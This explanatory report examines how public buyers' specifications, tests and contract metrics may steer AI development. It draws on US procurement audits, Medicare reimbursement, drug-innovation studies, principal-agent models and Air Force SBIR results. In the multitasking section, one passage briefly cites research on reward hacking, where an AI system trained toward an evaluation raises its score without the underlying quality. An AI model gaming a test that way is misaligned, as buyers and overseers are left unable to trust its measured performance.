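# How the metrics of large public buyers shape which AI capabilities get built

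## What large public buyers specify, test and pay for

The OECD's *AI in public procurement* reports that governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, spend about 13% of GDP on public procurement, the buying of goods and services from outside suppliers. AI is a small but fast-growing part of that. US agencies buy software that identifies possible military targets in aerial imagery, software that matches travellers' faces at airports, and chatbots for office staff. Officials usually have to write down what they want, compare offers by stated rules and account for the money afterwards. Much of this is expressed in numbers, such as a minimum accuracy, a test score or a price per use.

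A vendor who wants to sell to a large public buyer has a reason to build towards the buyer's metrics. It is hard to establish whether vendors do so, and whether they end up with different AI from what they would have built anyway. This section first describes how buyers use metrics when they specify, test and pay for AI.

### One purchase, from need to renewal

In January 2026, the US Department of the Interior's chief information officer and the official in charge of its acquisitions set out how the department must buy AI (McInerny and Brandon, *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). Suppose that one of its bureaus wants software to map burned buildings from aerial photographs after a wildfire. Most of the real examples compared with this purchase below come from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor,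 examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies.

**Need.** Programme staff first identify the foreseeable uses and risks. They also decide whether the use is "high-impact", which broadly means that the software's output would be the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. The need may already include a number that changes what is required, such as a 48-hour deadline for a damage map.

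A specification is a written statement of what a product must do or be, issued before vendors bid. A specification for the wildfire software might require it to find nine in ten destroyed houses. The Defense Department first funded Project Maven, its programme for finding potential targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as quickly as possible. Officials told GAO that they then had no way to hold vendors to account for weekly deliverables. They are now writing metrics and model performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

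In the call for offers, the bureau publishes the specification and the rules of the contest. McInerny and Brandon want the call to be performance-based wherever practicable, meaning that it states the required result and leaves the method to the vendor. Many purchases skip this step or treat it as a formality. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a planning tool through an existing contract because a new one would have missed its deadlines. As a result, it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, acquired maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot nobody had requested.

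An evaluation criterion is a test or scale that a buyer uses to rank competing offers. For example, GSA's USAi platform gives federal staff access to several companies' chat models, and GSA officials run the models through a suite of reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts. They also use repeated testing to judge whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. The White House budget office advises agencies to test on data that vendors cannot see and that resembles the data in actual use. This is sound advice, but agencies often lack the skills to follow it. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) who were buying software to help assess benefits claims told GAO that they struggled to write effective evaluation factors because they lacked technical experts.

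Once a contract is awarded, the vendor's promises become obligations. Interior's terms require vendors to patch critical security holes, or have a patch available, within 30 days. The department should also require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to restore the old version if the new one falls short. This second requirement is important for AI because the model in use a year after award may not be the one evaluators tested. Either requirement can serve as a contract metric, a quantity measured after award on which payment, renewal or termination depends. The 30-day limit becomes one if the department can withhold payment or end the contract when the vendor misses it.

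**Payment.** The unit of payment affects the buyer's costs and the vendor's incentives. The Army rejected proposals for targeting software on its new XM-30 infantry combat vehicle that were priced at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year in licence fees. It is looking for a cheaper licensing model. GSA chose usage pricing for USAi because it expected most employees to use the chatbots only lightly. Unlike a per-seat licence, which earns the vendor the same from an idle user as from a busy one, usage pricing means the vendor has to give people a reason to come back.

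When a contract's term ends, the agency extends it or lets it lapse, ideally after reviewing the results. In January 2023 VA dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking, because officials judged that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. FEMA staff noticed that a damage-mapping model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart and told the vendor, but kept no written record. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, though by February 2026 its parent department reported that the effort had been retired.

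"Buyer metric" will serve as the common name for specifications, evaluation criteria and contract metrics when the difference does not matter.

### A military, an insurer and a set of offices

The US Defense Department pays for and uses the products whose requirements it writes, so a complaint from the field can in principle lead to a new clause in the next contract. It also has unusual freedom in how it contracts. It can use "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most ordinary federal purchasing rules, to pay for prototypes and then move to production with the same firm. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, though actual spending can be far lower.

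The larger figures in circulation are budget requests. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy" in fiscal year 2027. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides this into $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, $46 billion for AI infrastructure, $2.4 billion for classified "AI-enabled deterrence" and $0.5 billion for a set of showcase AI projects. The trade outlet MeriTalk groups the spending differently and counts $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, including the same $46 billion. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists a further $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Much of this money would buy computing centres, aircraft and training for operators, so the totals are a poor guide to how much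 the department pays for any particular ability in a model.

Congress has also not granted the $102.5 billion, which is part of a $350 billion request that the administration wanted passed by reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House and Senate budget resolutions offered $60 billion for defence in total, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (August 2026). The matter was still open in late October, when *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026) set out what Congress had left to decide after the midterm elections. A stopgap law freezes Pentagon spending at earlier levels until 11 December (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*), and the department generally cannot start new programmes under such a law. The most realistic figure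 for drones may be the $6.2 billion for drone and counter-drone systems in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, though that bill is still some way from becoming law.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and people with long-term disabilities. It spent $1.1 trillion in 2024, according to *Improving payment incentives in Medicare* (2026), a report from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on the programme. Almost none of that goes directly to software companies. Zabinski, Druckman and colleagues explain in *Paying for software technologies in Medicare* (2025) that a company usually supplies its algorithm to a doctor for a subscription or a fee per click, and the doctor bills the insurer for a service that includes it. The doctor chooses the product, and Medicare decides whether to reimburse the doctor. Because Medicare buys software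 indirectly, without issuing specifications or ranking bids, nearly all its influence comes from its payment decisions.

The National Institutes of Health's *Reimbursement Knowledge Guide for Medical Devices*, written for inventors, divides reimbursement into coverage (whether the insurer pays for this kind of device), coding (the identifier that goes on the claim) and payment (how much the insurer pays). To be covered, a device must fit a benefit category named in law, not be excluded by law, and be "reasonable and necessary". Zabinski and colleagues note that medical software can meet the legal requirements without evidence that it improves outcomes or is cost-effective, but the one commercial insurer they interviewed required proof of a net benefit to patients. One buyer can therefore reward a clinical trial while another buyer of the same algorithm rewards a successful application for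 a billing code.

Medicare's separate payments for AI software are tiny. In 2023 hospital outpatient departments billed Medicare $12.7 million for software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. No other billing code for software passed $0.3 million in that payment system, and none passed $0.2 million under the fee schedule for physicians. Hospitals received another $3.2 million in new technology add-on payments, a temporary supplement to the fixed price of a stay, for the only software product that qualified at the time. Across all 19 billing codes and the add-on payments, the total is at most about $25 million, or roughly one dollar in every 44,000 that Medicare spends. This estimate excludes software that hospitals pay for out of the fixed price, and spending by the private plans that many Medicare patients choose.

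Medicare's influence comes mostly from other insurers copying its decisions. Developers told Zabinski and colleagues that once Medicare pays for an item, other insurers often follow. The study interviewed only four developers, who also said they still had to win over state programmes and commercial insurers one by one, but NIH gives inventors the same general account. A dominant buyer is one large enough that vendors plan products around its terms. In a market as small as scan-reading software, Medicare's $25 million and the insurers that follow it might be enough to make it one.

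Civilian agencies, the third setting, mostly buy software that already exists. Executive orders of March and April 2025 directed them to prefer commercial products and to consolidate their purchasing in GSA, which by August 2025 had government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Buying off the shelf is quick, whereas VA leaders told GAO that contracts under the ordinary rules can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. But an agency that buys a standard product has little chance to specify a different one. Its remaining influence comes largely from tests and contract clauses, including the recent federal clauses on truthfulness and neutrality.

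Official figures on AI spending by civilian agencies are scarce. GAO cites about $1.7 billion that Congress recently appropriated for AI across the government, and the OECD reports $3.3 billion in federal AI-related contracts for 2022. These figures don't show a trend, because one counts appropriations and the other contracts, and neither separates out the civilian agencies. For comparison, GAO puts corporate investment in AI in 2024 at over $250 billion.

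### What would count as steering

A public buyer steers AI development when its metrics change what developers build. If GSA tests five chat models and buys the best one, federal staff get a better chatbot, but no developer has done anything differently. GSA steers development if a developer sees the tests and assigns engineers to a weakness it would otherwise have left alone, or neglects an ability because the tests don't cover it. Incentives explain why a firm would respond this way, but showing that it did requires evidence, which comes in three grades.

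The weakest grade of evidence shows only that the buyer asked for something. It is easy to find because procurement requirements are documented. Anyone can read the Interior Department's 30-day patching rule, for example, but it only shows what officials wanted, not what engineers did.

Better evidence would show that the product changed, such as test scores from before and after the request or the developer's release notes. This evidence is often missing. FEMA told its vendor about the trouble with dwelling types, but staff documented neither the problem nor the advice, so the agency has no baseline for checking whether the product improved. GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from their AI purchases, so FEMA is probably typical.

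The strongest claim about a buyer's influence is that the product would not have changed without the buyer's demand, and records of the product alone cannot show this. In a hypothetical example, an agency demands better damage maps, and its vendor's accuracy rises from 70% to 85% over the next two years. AI systems have been improving at almost everything, regardless of what buyers demanded, so some of that gain may have happened anyway. Estimating the demand's effect requires a comparison group of similar developers who had no prospect of selling to that agency during the same two years. If their accuracy rose from 70% to 82%, then 12 of the vendor's 15 points would probably have come anyway, leaving about three attributable to the agency's demand.

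Good comparison groups are hard to find. The firms that bid for a government contract may already have been heading in the direction the government wanted, and so would have pulled ahead of other firms without the contract. A vendor may even have suggested the requirement after building the feature. Both problems make the buyer's influence look larger than it is. Studies can also underestimate a real effect if firms outside the contract copy the improvement, or if the vendor adds it to products it sells to everyone, because the comparison group then improves too. This risk is greatest for general-purpose models, since one company may sell much the same system to a ministry, a hospital and a bank.

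## Why a buyer's measure can redirect a developer's effort

Directed innovation is the idea that firms choose which kinds of invention to pursue, as well as how much to invent, based on expected profit. Economists have tested it in medicine, where good comparison groups are easier to find than in AI because drug markets sometimes grow for reasons unrelated to the drugs on sale. If the idea holds, a large buyer should pull research towards whatever it pays for. Contract theory helps explain what happens when the buyer can pay only for what it can measure or write down.

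### More patients, more new drugs

A correlation between sales and invention proves little, because better products also attract more customers. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), avoided this problem by using the American baby boom. People of different ages take different drugs, so as the boomers grew older, demand moved from drugs for the young towards drugs for the middle-aged. They sorted drugs into 33 categories and worked out how much each age group spends on each. They then held those spending patterns fixed and let only population and incomes change between 1970 and 2000, so a successful new drug could not inflate the estimate of its own market.

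They found that when a category's potential market grew by 1%, about 4% more new non-generic drugs entered it. That seems too large, but part of the explanation is that actual use also rose by about 4% for each 1% of potential growth, so new drugs increased roughly in line with actual use. The result held up when they controlled for public research funding and for earlier trends. But if every category counts equally, instead of in proportion to spending, the 4% falls to 1.8% and is no longer statistically significant. Much the same happens when antibiotics are excluded.

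The estimate also concerns the composition of research, since it compares drug categories within the same period. Without the controls for period, the figure drops to 0.22%. Acemoglu and Linn warn that total research may respond quite differently, but composition is more relevant to a buyer trying to steer developers.

Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), studied a case closer to a public buyer's decision. In 1991 US health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare began to cover flu vaccination in full. An earlier law had shielded the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. Officials wanted more people to get existing vaccines, but all three policies also made new vaccines against the six affected diseases or disease groups more profitable. Finkelstein compared these with 26 unaffected diseases. Before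 the policies, companies started about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each affected disease. Afterwards they started about 1.2 more a year than the comparison group's trend would suggest. The increase began only when the policies took effect, which makes it less likely that officials were just responding to scientific progress that would have led to more trials anyway.

This is evidence of the strongest grade, since much of the change would probably not have happened without the policies. But companies spent only about 6 cents more on research for each extra dollar of expected annual revenue. Finkelstein also found no clear increase in animal trials or patents, though her data on these were poorer. Companies seem to have already had technically feasible vaccines that were not worth testing in people until the market grew. An AI developer might similarly finish a half-built feature for a new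 customer long before it starts a new line of research.

Extra research is also not always useful. The existing hepatitis B vaccine was 95% effective, so Finkelstein judged that about $20 million of extra work a year only helped companies take sales from each other. Flu vaccines were 58% effective, so they had more room to improve. She credited the Medicare policy with a nasal flu vaccine that regulators approved in 2003. She valued the vaccine's benefits at $4.3 billion a year, more than the policy achieved by getting people vaccinated. That estimate is fragile because it assumes that regulators would later approve the vaccine for the elderly and that all elderly patients would use it.

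Clemens and Olsen (2021), in *Medicare and the Rise of American Medical Patenting*, estimate that the introduction of Medicare raised patenting of medical equipment by 20 to 30%. They attribute about half of this increase to doctors, who treated more well-insured patients and so noticed more problems with their equipment. A buyer may therefore influence development simply by giving a product many users.

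In all these studies, the size of the market or the profit in it varied. None of them tested what happens when a buyer changes how it measures performance, which is the situation a developer faces with a benchmark or a contract metric.

### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard account of the multitasking problem, in which paying for one measured task draws effort away from valuable tasks that are not measured. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, teachers will probably work harder on the basic skills in the test, and they may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test does not cover.

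In their model, a worker adds effort to each task until a little more of it costs the worker as much as it earns. Call the measured task 1 and the unmeasured task 2. The best rate of pay for task 1 is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much harder one task gets as the worker does more of the other. The numerator is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator lowers the rate further when the measure is noisy (σ₁²) and the worker dislikes risk (r).

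The argument depends mostly on C₁₂. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and the employer should pay less for the measured one than its value alone would suggest, possibly even a negative rate. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements. Teaching the basics then makes the higher skills easier to teach, so the employer should pay more for test scores.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why homeowners so rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and miserable. A completion date is easier to measure than care or helpful advice. If a careless job is worthless to the homeowner and the builder can shift attention freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed draws all the attention away from care, so the best contract is a fixed sum. This result assumes that the builder will do some careful work without a bonus, out of pride or habit. Commercial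 buyers, who can specify and check quality, do put completion bonuses in their contracts.

An employer can also split up the tasks, giving the measurable tasks to a worker with strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed wage. That would be awkward in AI, because accuracy on a buyer's test and good behaviour outside it are usually properties of the same model.

A footnote in the paper describes a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a state test. This is gaming, or raising a measured score without improving what the score was meant to stand for. It is worse than the ordinary multitasking problem because the school does not even get the basic skills it paid for. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same theory within AI development, with the AI system in place of the worker and the designer's evaluation in place of pay. If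 a developer trains a model towards a buyer's test, the test could therefore distort both what the developer chooses to work on and what the model learns.

### What the contract leaves out

Fixed pay is the cautious choice in the builder's case, but it works less well when the supplier keeps whatever it saves. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows this with private prisons. The paper is about non-contractible quality, which the buyer cares about and may even observe, but which nobody can describe well enough for a court to enforce.

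In their model, a government pays a contractor a fixed price for a basic service. The contractor can spend effort on cutting costs, which usually lowers quality, or on raising quality. Neither breaches the contract. The contractor keeps all the savings from a cost cut while the government bears all the lost quality, so the contractor keeps cutting until the last dollar of effort saves only one dollar. It should stop earlier, when the saving from that last dollar minus the lost quality is worth one dollar. The contractor also invests too little in improving quality, because it has to ask the government for more money to make an improvement and gets only half of the gain.

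US prison contracts are long and detailed, but they still leave gaps. The profession's accreditation body had 463 standards for adult prisons, most of which required a prison to have a written policy without specifying what it should contain. An AI contract would leave the same gap if it required a vendor to have a testing policy but set no standard for the tests. At an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the contract specified the types of workers to hire, but the operator could still employ guards whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The operator had also broken the contract's training rules, so part of the failure was poor enforcement.

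Hart and colleagues admitted that they had very little evidence on prison quality. A much better test comes from ambulances in Stockholm, where chance largely decides whether a patient gets a public or a private one. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, found that private ambulances cost less and did better on measures in the contract, such as response time. But mortality was not in the contract, and their patients had a 1.4% higher risk of dying within three years, or about 420 more deaths a year. The firms appear to have saved money on the quality of their staff.

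One could reply that Stockholm simply wrote a bad contract. *Procure better*, a project at IFN, the Swedish research institute where Tyrefors works, studies a later change in the region's requirements and expertise to see whether a more skilled buyer can close the gap.

Hart and colleagues would probably have been optimistic about military AI. They argue that private firms should design weapons because innovation matters a great deal and the government can protect quality with well-specified performance requirements. This is plausible for a missile's range but less so for software that picks out possible targets, and GAO reported that Project Maven began without well-defined requirements. Competition also offers some protection, but it works best when customers can judge quality for themselves.

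### A developer with two capabilities

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer chooses how much effort to put into a capability that a public buyer measures (e₁) and into one that it does not (e₂). For the wildfire software, e₁ might go into finding destroyed houses and e₂ into telling types of dwelling apart. The developer's total cost is

½(e₁² + e₂²) + γ·e₁·e₂

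The squared terms make each extra unit of effort cost more than the last. γ plays the same role as C₁₂ above. When it is positive, work on one capability raises the cost of work on the other, perhaps because both need the same engineers.

The public buyer has a share s of the market and pays w for each unit of e₁. It pays nothing for e₂, however much it might value it, because it has no measure to pay by. Other customers notice both capabilities and pay v₁ and v₂ for them. Averaged over the whole market, the developer earns these amounts per unit of effort:

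A = s·w + (1−s)·v₁ for the measured capability

B = (1−s)·v₂ for the unmeasured one

B shrinks as s grows, because more of the market belongs to a buyer that pays nothing for e₂. The developer adds effort of each kind until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so that A = e₁ + γe₂ and B = e₂ + γe₁. Solving the two equations together gives

e₁ = (A − γB)/(1 − γ²)

e₂ = (B − γA)/(1 − γ²)

Each kind of effort rises with its own reward and, when γ is positive, falls with the reward for the other. The formulas hold for γ between −1 and 1, as long as neither effort is negative. Suppose γ is 0.5, other customers pay 1 for each capability, and the public buyer pays 2 for the measured one.

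| Buyer's market share (s) | A | B | Measured effort (e₁) | Unmeasured effort (e₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |

A buyer with 1% of the market barely changes the developer's plans. A buyer with 20% cuts the developer's effort on the unmeasured capability by 60%, and a buyer with a third or more cuts it to zero. The effect on actual AI firms therefore depends heavily on the buyer's share of their revenue.

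Unmeasured effort falls for two reasons. The public buyer replaces customers who would have paid for it, and the extra work on the measured capability makes unmeasured effort more expensive. If γ were zero, only the first reason would apply, and a buyer with a 20% share would cut unmeasured effort by only 20%.

The buyer may be no better off. Total effort is 1.33 in every row because the 2 that the buyer pays for one capability happens to equal what other customers pay for both combined. If the buyer valued the two capabilities equally, it would pay double for the measured one and get a product worth as much to it as before.

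### Where AI development departs from the model

The sign of γ is the biggest uncertainty. A single training run may improve both capabilities. More and better aerial images, for example, would probably help software both to find destroyed houses and to tell a mobile home from a bungalow. If γ is −0.5, the 20% buyer reduces unmeasured effort by only 7%. If that buyer also pays 4 instead of 2, unmeasured effort rises by 7%, because the measured work makes the unmeasured work so much cheaper. γ could easily be positive for other pairs, such as speed and thoroughness.

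γ also depends on how easily a firm can expand. Finkelstein checked whether the extra vaccine trials had displaced trials for other diseases and found no sign of it. She thought displacement unlikely anyway, since drug companies could raise the money and find the volunteers. An AI developer that can hire more engineers and rent more computers has less need to take them from other work, although the most experienced researchers are presumably harder to add.

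In the model, every customer gets the same product. A real developer could make a model variant, a version tuned separately for one customer or type of customer, without changing everyone else's product. Whether this is profitable depends on how much work the versions share. With the numbers in the table and a 20% buyer, developing two products from scratch would earn about a third less profit than selling one compromise product to everyone. A variant that needs only cheap tuning at the end of development could well be worth making, and then the buyer's metric would have little effect on other customers.

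Finally, a buyer that can endanger a developer's other sales has more influence than its own spending suggests. Suppose the 1% buyer demands measured effort of 1.0 and threatens to leave otherwise. Complying would cost the developer about 5.5% of its profit, while losing the buyer would cost only about 2%, so the developer would refuse. But if refusing put 5% of the market at risk, because other customers followed the buyer or had to obey it, refusing would cost about 10% of profit. The developer would then comply, and unmeasured effort would fall to 0.49.

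## Specifications: naming the product or inviting proposals

The models in the last section assume that the buyer knows which capability to pay for, but often it doesn't. A specification can describe the product in detail or invite firms to propose whatever they think the buyer could use. A detailed specification gives developers a clearer target, but it requires the buyer to pick a good one. The best evidence on this choice comes from the US Air Force, which ran both kinds of competition at the same time.

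### Two contests at the Air Force

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) pays small firms for applied research, with a small award to show that an idea is feasible and then a larger one to build a prototype. By the mid-2010s defence officials worried that some small firms relied on repeated SBIR awards while producing little that the military used, and that the big contractors were falling behind. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a Microeconomic Insights summary by the economists who studied the reform that followed, measures innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them. On this measure, the big contractors did about 15% better than similar firms outside defence in 1976, but 15% to 40% worse by 2019.

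The Air Force had always told SBIR applicants exactly what it wanted, such as a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, safe lithium-ion batteries for nuclear missiles, or a model of cyber attacks based on game theory. In 2018 it kept these Conventional competitions but added Open ones, in which a firm could propose any technology the Air Force might need. The Open competitions were aimed at firms already developing something for commercial customers. A first-phase Open award paid about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months in a Conventional competition. The Open winner had to look for a part of the Air Force that might buy its product and write a report on whether the idea would work.

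Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, estimated how winning each kind of award affected a firm. The Air Force scores every application on technology, team and commercial potential, then funds those with the highest totals until the money runs out. Because this process is meant to pick the better firms, comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading. A regression discontinuity design instead compares firms just above the funding cutoff with firms just below it. These firms are probably much alike except for the award, so if the winners do clearly better at the cutoff, the award is the likely reason.

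This only works if nobody can nudge a favourite over the line. Howell and colleagues found no bunching of applicants just above it, and the firms on either side looked similar before the decision. For 81% of applicants, at least one of the three scores overlapped with scores on the other side of the line, so a single evaluator would have struggled to fix the result. In simplified form, their model is

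Y = β₁·Award + β₂·(Award × Open) + controls for rank, score and competition

Y is an outcome, such as whether the firm later raised venture capital. Award is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and Open is 1 for Open competitions and 0 for Conventional ones. The effect of a Conventional award is therefore β₁, and the effect of an Open award is β₁ + β₂. For later defence contracts, β₁ is −8.6 percentage points and β₂ is 20.0, so an Open award raises a firm's chance of getting one by 11.4 points.

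The main sample has 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023.

| Outcome after the decision | Average among all applicants | Effect of a Conventional award (points) | Effect of an Open award (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
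| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| Two or more SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

For the first four outcomes, the gap between the two programmes is statistically significant. The Conventional programme's only benefit to a firm was a better chance of another SBIR award, and officials wanted to break this pattern of repeat awards. That estimate is uncertain in the main sample but much more certain in data from 2003 to 2016. Conventional awards did not improve the other outcomes in those years either, so the Open competitions had not simply drawn away the good projects.

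The direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact sizes. The 1,056 Open applicants competed in only six contests, a small number for judging how much results vary by chance. In a stricter test on the 811 firms closest to the line, the probability of seeing such a gap in defence contracts by chance is between 5% and 7%, though the venture capital result holds up easily. The estimates have also changed since the 2021 version, in which an Open award raised the chance of a defence contract by 7.5 percentage points and of venture capital by 5.4, according to a summary published by the Cato Institute.

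Howell and colleagues also define "military adoption" broadly. They count any later Defense Department contract above $50,000, because SBIR technology can reach the forces only through such a contract. But the contract may be for something other than the technology in the proposal. One of their success stories, a rocket company called Aevum, won an Open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September. The award paid for a three-month study, which is very unlikely to have led to a launch contract within two months. Across the whole sample, winning an Open award clearly helped firms sell to the military, which is slightly different from the military adopting the technology they proposed.

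### Openness or different applicants

The Open competitions attracted somewhat smaller firms, with 18 employees on average compared with 23 for Conventional applicants. More of the Open applicants had already raised venture capital (9.7% compared with 2.3%). If such firms are just better at turning a small award into a business, the Air Force could have invited them to its Conventional competitions without making the reform.

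Controlling for a firm's age, size and field of technology barely changes the results. The gap between Open and Conventional awards in later defence contracts falls from 20.0 points to 18.6. Start-ups don't explain the gap either, since it is 29 points among older firms and a statistically insignificant 16 among younger ones. For venture capital, by contrast, the gap is 22 points among younger firms and almost nothing among older ones, so Open awards seem to attract investors only to firms they might have backed anyway.

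A more convincing comparison uses 507 firms that had applied to Conventional competitions before 2018 and later applied to an Open one. These firms were clearly willing to work to a military specification. With all the controls, winning an Open award still raised their chances of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points and of a highly original patent by about 11. The effect on venture capital was about 6 points and no longer statistically significant.

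Howell and colleagues also compared how open the competitions were within the Conventional programme. They converted each proposal's summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how widely the proposals in each competition varied. A call to modify one model of landing-gear fatigue drew near-identical proposals, while a call for weather measurements to support drones drew a wide range. Winning an award reduced a firm's chance of a later patent by 3.4 percentage points in the narrower competitions and raised it by about 4 in the broadest third. This is good evidence that specificity itself matters for invention, although the measure is based on what firms proposed and only indirectly reflects what the Air Force asked for.

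In the same test for defence contracts, the advantage of the broader competitions is small and disappears once controls are added. One possible reason is that "Open" changed several things at once. It let the firm choose the technology, but it also required the firm to find a potential customer inside the Air Force, and that search alone could explain many of the extra contracts. Howell and colleagues ruled out some of the other changes as explanations, such as the number of applicants and the higher share of winners. They also calculated that, on pessimistic assumptions, hidden differences between applicants could account for about half of the gap in defence contracts and venture capital, so openness could still explain some of it.

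### How far the result reaches AI software

Open calls may work at least as well for AI, because Howell and colleagues suggest that they suit technologies with many civilian uses and easily swapped parts. In a larger sample from 2003 to 2019, the Open advantage in defence contracts was 9.4 points for all firms and 16.4 for firms listed in an investment database as outside the aerospace and defence industry. A company that sells image-recognition software to insurers may know that the software could also map bomb damage, even if no Air Force official has thought to ask for this use.

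The study provides less evidence about software specifically. It used an automatic method to classify proposals as software or hardware, and its versions differ on which applicants proposed more software. The Cato Institute's summary describes Open applicants as more often software firms, but in the later paper software makes up under 30% of the Open applicants nearest the funding line and almost 60% of the Conventional ones. The separate estimates are too imprecise to show whether openness helps software more than hardware.

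The awards also ended in 2019, before companies were selling today's general-purpose models, and $50,000 matters only to a small firm. Scale AI, which became known for preparing training data, entered defence work through the Open programme, as did the weapons maker Anduril. The findings apply most naturally to firms like these, or to a start-up adapting someone else's model to wildfire maps. OpenAI or Google would not change a training run for $50,000, and neither needs an Air Force report to attract investors.

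A bigger gap is that the outcomes are contracts, investment and patents, which don't show whether a product gained a capability. A Conventional winner may have delivered exactly the coating the Air Force ordered and patented nothing. In that case, the Conventional competition steered development more tightly than the Open one, but the result was of little use to anyone else. An Open competition gives up most of that control. It draws firms towards the military as a customer and leaves them to work out which capabilities the military will pay for.

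### The people behind the specification

Whether a buyer can pick a good target depends on its staff. In *Buyers' role in innovation procurement*, Decarolis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how much staff matter by looking at what happened when a buying office unexpectedly lost people. They did not simply compare good and bad offices, because strong offices may also get the most promising projects.

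The researchers studied 1,750 federal research contracts from 2006 to 2012, mostly military and worth $10.8 billion in all, excluding SBIR awards. Firms that patent an invention made under a federal contract must cite the contract in the patent, so the researchers could match patents to contracts. They counted deaths among each office's younger, better-paid staff in the six months before an award. They could not see who had worked on which contract, so they used age and salary to pick out likely managers whose deaths were probably sudden.

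Their main result is that a rise of one percentage point in the share of these staff who died led to 32.3% fewer patents per contract, 20.5% fewer citations per patent and 34.3% fewer patent claims, the statements that define what a patent covers. A rise of that size would be very unusual, since the share was 0.21% or less in 99% of the observations. At 0.21%, the same estimate implies about 8% fewer patents. Since the average contract produced 0.13 patents, a hundred contracts would yield roughly 12 instead of 13. Most contracts produced no patents, so the size of the effect is sensitive to how the researchers handled the zeros, though the direction stayed the same.

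Deaths across the office staff as a whole made no clear difference to patents, which counts against grief or general disruption as the explanation. Deaths in the six months after an award did not reduce the number of patents, although they were associated with fewer citations. The damage appeared in the Army and Air Force, where project managers tend to have technical knowledge, but not in the Navy, where they are more often administrators. Decarolis and colleagues conclude that offices lose specialised knowledge they cannot quickly replace, and that this knowledge matters most while they are designing a contract and choosing the winner.

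They cannot separate those two jobs, even though the difference affects the choice between open and tight specifications. An open call spares officials from predicting what a good product would look like, but they still have to recognise one when it arrives, perhaps in a field they don't know. The benefits officials at Veterans Affairs who struggled to write evaluation factors for AI software would have had trouble with an open call as well.

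### A national list of functions

A bad specification does more harm when it covers an entire industry than when it covers one research award, because every vendor has to follow it, including those with better ideas. The United States set an industry-wide specification for electronic health records. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered each doctor up to $44,000 through Medicare, or $63,750 through Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and offered hospitals far more. To collect the money, doctors and hospitals had to buy certified software and put it to "meaningful use". From 2015 Medicare also cut its payments to those who had not done so.

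Officials drew up two matching lists. The first was a specification for vendors, setting out the functions that software needed for certification. The second set out how much doctors had to use those functions. In the first stage, which began in 2011, a doctor had to meet 15 core objectives and five more chosen from a menu of ten. The doctor had to keep a current list of problems for more than 80% of patients, record smoking status for more than half of those aged 13 or over, and send more than 40% of prescriptions electronically. The software also had to check for dangerous combinations of drugs. The second list worked like a contract metric, except that the doctor, rather than the vendor, lost the money if the numbers fell short.

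The second stage, from 2014, went further by requiring software that let patients view, download and send their own records. More than 5% of a doctor's patients also had to do so. Doctors objected that they could not control what their patients did online, and officials later reduced the requirement to a single patient.

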